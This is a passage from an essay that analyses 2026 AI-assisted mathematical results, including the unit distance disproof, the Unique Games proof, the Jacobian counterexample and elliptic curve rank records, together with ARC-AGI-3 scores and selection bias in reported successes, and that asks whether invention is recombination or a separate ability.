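As with partial credit, the solver needs far fewer trials if it can recognise each correct hint separately. With three hints of seven bits each, finding them one at a time takes at most 384 trials, compared with about two million for all three at once. Sawin's observation matters here because moving to a different field brings no improvement until the degree also grows. A solver who judges progress by the bound alone sees no benefit until both steps are taken, much like a network that has to learn several variables at once.

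### A possible step in between

Part of that leap can be broken into smaller steps. After OpenAI's announcement, someone using Anthropic's model Mythos found a weaker construction that needs less number theory. Tao places it on a continuum with the other two constructions.

| Construction | Number of primes | Degree of the field | Unit distances, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's grid | Grows | Fixed | n^(1 + c/log log n) |
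| Found with Mythos | Grows | Grows | n^(1 + c/log log log n) |
| OpenAI's model | Fixed | Grows | n^(1 + c) |

(The constant c is positive but differs from row to row.)

The middle construction uses fields made by adding many square roots, which are much simpler than the Golod–Shafarevich towers. Tao can easily imagine a history in which people or AI found this construction first, as a fairly natural change to Erdős's grid, and later improved it by adding the towers. The strategy looks like a single jump, but it could have been reached in two smaller steps. This gives some support to treating new strategies and combinations as parts of one range. It doesn't show that OpenAI's model took the smaller steps, and the middle construction may have been easy to find only because people already knew the final one.

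### Constructions, counterexamples and records

The strongest testimony for invention concerns the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI's model proved in October 2026. The conjecture is about puzzles in which every rule links two variables, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. According to the conjecture, no efficient method can distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the rules can be satisfied at once from puzzles in which hardly any can, unless efficient methods also exist for a huge class of other hard problems. Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports the view of Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, that the proof uses a completely new construction.

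Moshkovitz would probably recognise a borrowed construction, and nobody made a similar claim about the unit distance proof, whose parts the experts could trace. Still, this is one early judgement. A construction can also be new even if the ideas that led to it were not, and the companion paper could separate the two for unit distances only after specialists had worked through the proof. Doing the same for the rest of the October results will take time. According to The Economist, quoted in The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026), OpenAI released 722 papers but published internal reasoning for only 10.

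The Jacobian conjecture shows how little a correct answer may reveal about strategy. It concerns maps that take several numbers to several others using polynomials, such as

(x, y) → (x + y², y).

This map has an inverse that is also made of polynomials, (x, y) → (x − y², y). Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches or shrinks small regions, is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that a polynomial map always has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant.

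In July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three variables. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) notes that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work leading to the map. The map is extremely quick to check, but brute force would be highly unlikely to find it (Tao, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, 2026). So the model, or the people guiding it, must have had some way to narrow the search. The map reveals only part of how this was done, since *Jacobian Conjecture* (Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen) shows that simple properties explain which terms appear in the polynomials but do not explain the coefficients.

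The records for elliptic curves probably didn't need a new strategy. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + Ax + B. Its rank is the number of independent families of solutions in fractions, and whether the rank can be arbitrarily high is an open question. Mathematicians took more than 18 years to get from a curve of rank at least 28 to one of rank at least 29, in August 2024. Two years later, as Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie* reports, Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell used Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and 31 within days. The fairly simple prompt contained a definition of rank and a request for a curve with 30 independent points.

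In October, Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li took back the record with a curve that has 32 independent points, listed on Andrej Dujella's page *Rank ≥ 32*. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) traces the year's AI-assisted records to a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006. The records are therefore closer to exploratory generalisation, which applies a known method to a harder case. They were still new to history, so a result can be new even when it comes from an existing strategy.

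### Games without instructions

In mathematics, a model may have read thousands of papers about the problem it is solving. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, removes much of that help. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting and watching what happens. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all the games, while leading models scored under 1%.

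In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. These results show that language models can work out unfamiliar tasks, which the March scores, eight months earlier, could have been taken to rule out.

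The scores don't show how the models improved. Developers may have trained them on many similar games, which would make a new game more familiar to them than to a person who has never seen the format. Astra's two scores also differ by almost 30 points, which shows that the software around a model can matter a great deal. And a game responds to every move, so a player can test a guess about the rules immediately, while OMEGA's quintic offers no such feedback.

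### The attempts that failed

Famous solutions are a selected sample. Wood points out in the companion paper that the unit distance result does not show all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. OpenAI did measure how often its models solve the problem with different amounts of computing. But the company chose this problem because a model had already solved it, so even a high success rate would be weak evidence of how well the models do on other open problems.

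For some attempts on whole lists of problems, we do know how many problems were tried. Quanta Magazine reports that a Google DeepMind agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. If that was the cost of every problem tried, each solution cost about 39 times as much. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems for the October release. OpenAI sorted the resulting papers into 372 families, roughly one for every 11 problems tried. The two lists contained different problems, so the figures can't measure progress between May and October, and neither shows how many of the solutions needed a new strategy.

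Costs can be misread in the same way. In August, OpenAI published ten advances by an early version of Astra and put the token cost of finding them at roughly $2,000. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, also by Mowshowitz, quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who says that the company tried other major problems without success. But it hadn't spent much on each problem, so these failures don't establish a limit on what the model can do either. By contrast, Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for the Millennium Prize Problems.

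How well models do also depends on what they are told about a problem. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two young enthusiasts who used GPT-5.2 on Erdős problems, found that it made little progress when they told it a problem was open. It did better when they made the problem sound easier than it was. OpenAI's October prompt likewise told the model to produce a full solution even if the problem was "open". Some earlier failures may therefore have come from giving up too soon, and a score of zero would not distinguish these from failures caused by a missing strategy.

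No one outside the companies knows exactly what the models trained on. Open problems are much better than benchmarks in this respect, because the training data can't contain a solution that doesn't exist. But some problems considered open have already been solved, and people have lost track of the solution. Barreto and Price thought a language model had solved an Erdős problem alone for the first time, until another user found that Erdős had resolved it himself in a 1977 paper. In September, OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An academic suggested that the model may have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies.

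A test with fresh problems avoids most of this. In the June round of First Proof, mathematicians posed ten research problems they had solved but not yet published, and experts graded the answers of four AI systems. None matched a top mathematician, according to Gulf News' *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won*. The systems included ChatGPT 5.5 Pro but not the strongest unreleased models, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The result now mainly shows that a model can solve a famous problem in May while comparable systems do poorly on less famous ones in June.

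### Recombination at a distance, or a separate ability

These results can be read as showing that invention is the recombination of less closely related ideas. The small models in the string experiment learned to nest functions that they had practised separately. OpenAI's model combined a grid from 1946 with a theory of towers from 1964 that geometers had no reason to know. On this reading, the two cases differ only in how closely related the combined ideas are, and a model with more knowledge and more time to reason will combine ideas that are less closely related. The unit distance proof fits this reading well, because its parts were known, its hints were probably short, and at least one intermediate construction lies between the old strategy and the new one.

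This reading can fit almost any result, since even the Unique Games proof is a combination of known moves if the moves are small enough. It needs a measure of distance, such as the length of Gowers's hints, to make a definite prediction. It would then predict that models succeed less and less often as the necessary hints get longer, and that no special kind of problem defeats them.

The other reading is that invention is a separate ability, the ability to form a concept or construction that existing ones don't supply. If so, models will do well where the tools already exist and stall where mathematicians have to build new theory. Many people held some version of this view early in the year. In February, Lauren Williams of Harvard told the Harvard Gazette, in *When you do the math, humans still rule* (2026), that AI was "not so good at making a creative leap" far from problems already solved.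 Gowers was relieved in May to learn that the model had found a counterexample and not a proof, because he thought a proof would have needed a major new idea.

That position has become harder to defend. If Moshkovitz is right, a model has since supplied a new construction for a proof. In September, after the Navier–Stokes solution, Gowers told Mint that a model capable of this would probably be capable of much else (*AI is powerful enough to crack our hardest math problems*). Someone who believes in the separate ability can reply that solving problems is only part of mathematics, and that building theories or asking good questions may still need something more. Gowers made the same distinction in May, although he expected AI to become good at those activities soon.

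The proof of the Riemann hypothesis isn't yet evidence for either reading. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and Tao said mathematicians had learned almost nothing from it mathematically, as The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports. Since nobody has digested the proof yet, it may or may not contain a powerful new concept.

Whether distant recombination counts as transformative is easier to settle, because it depends on a definition. Transformative generalisation requires a different strategy where the practised one fails. Erdős's strategy fails in every fixed field, and the model's strategy reverses which quantity stays fixed and which one grows, so the disproof qualifies even if every part of it was old. It is not a transformation in Boden's sense, because it didn't change the rules for what counts as a valid arrangement of points. But it did change what mathematicians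 try. Bloom and three others soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about the sums and products of sets of real numbers, and letting the degree grow is now called "vertical amplification".
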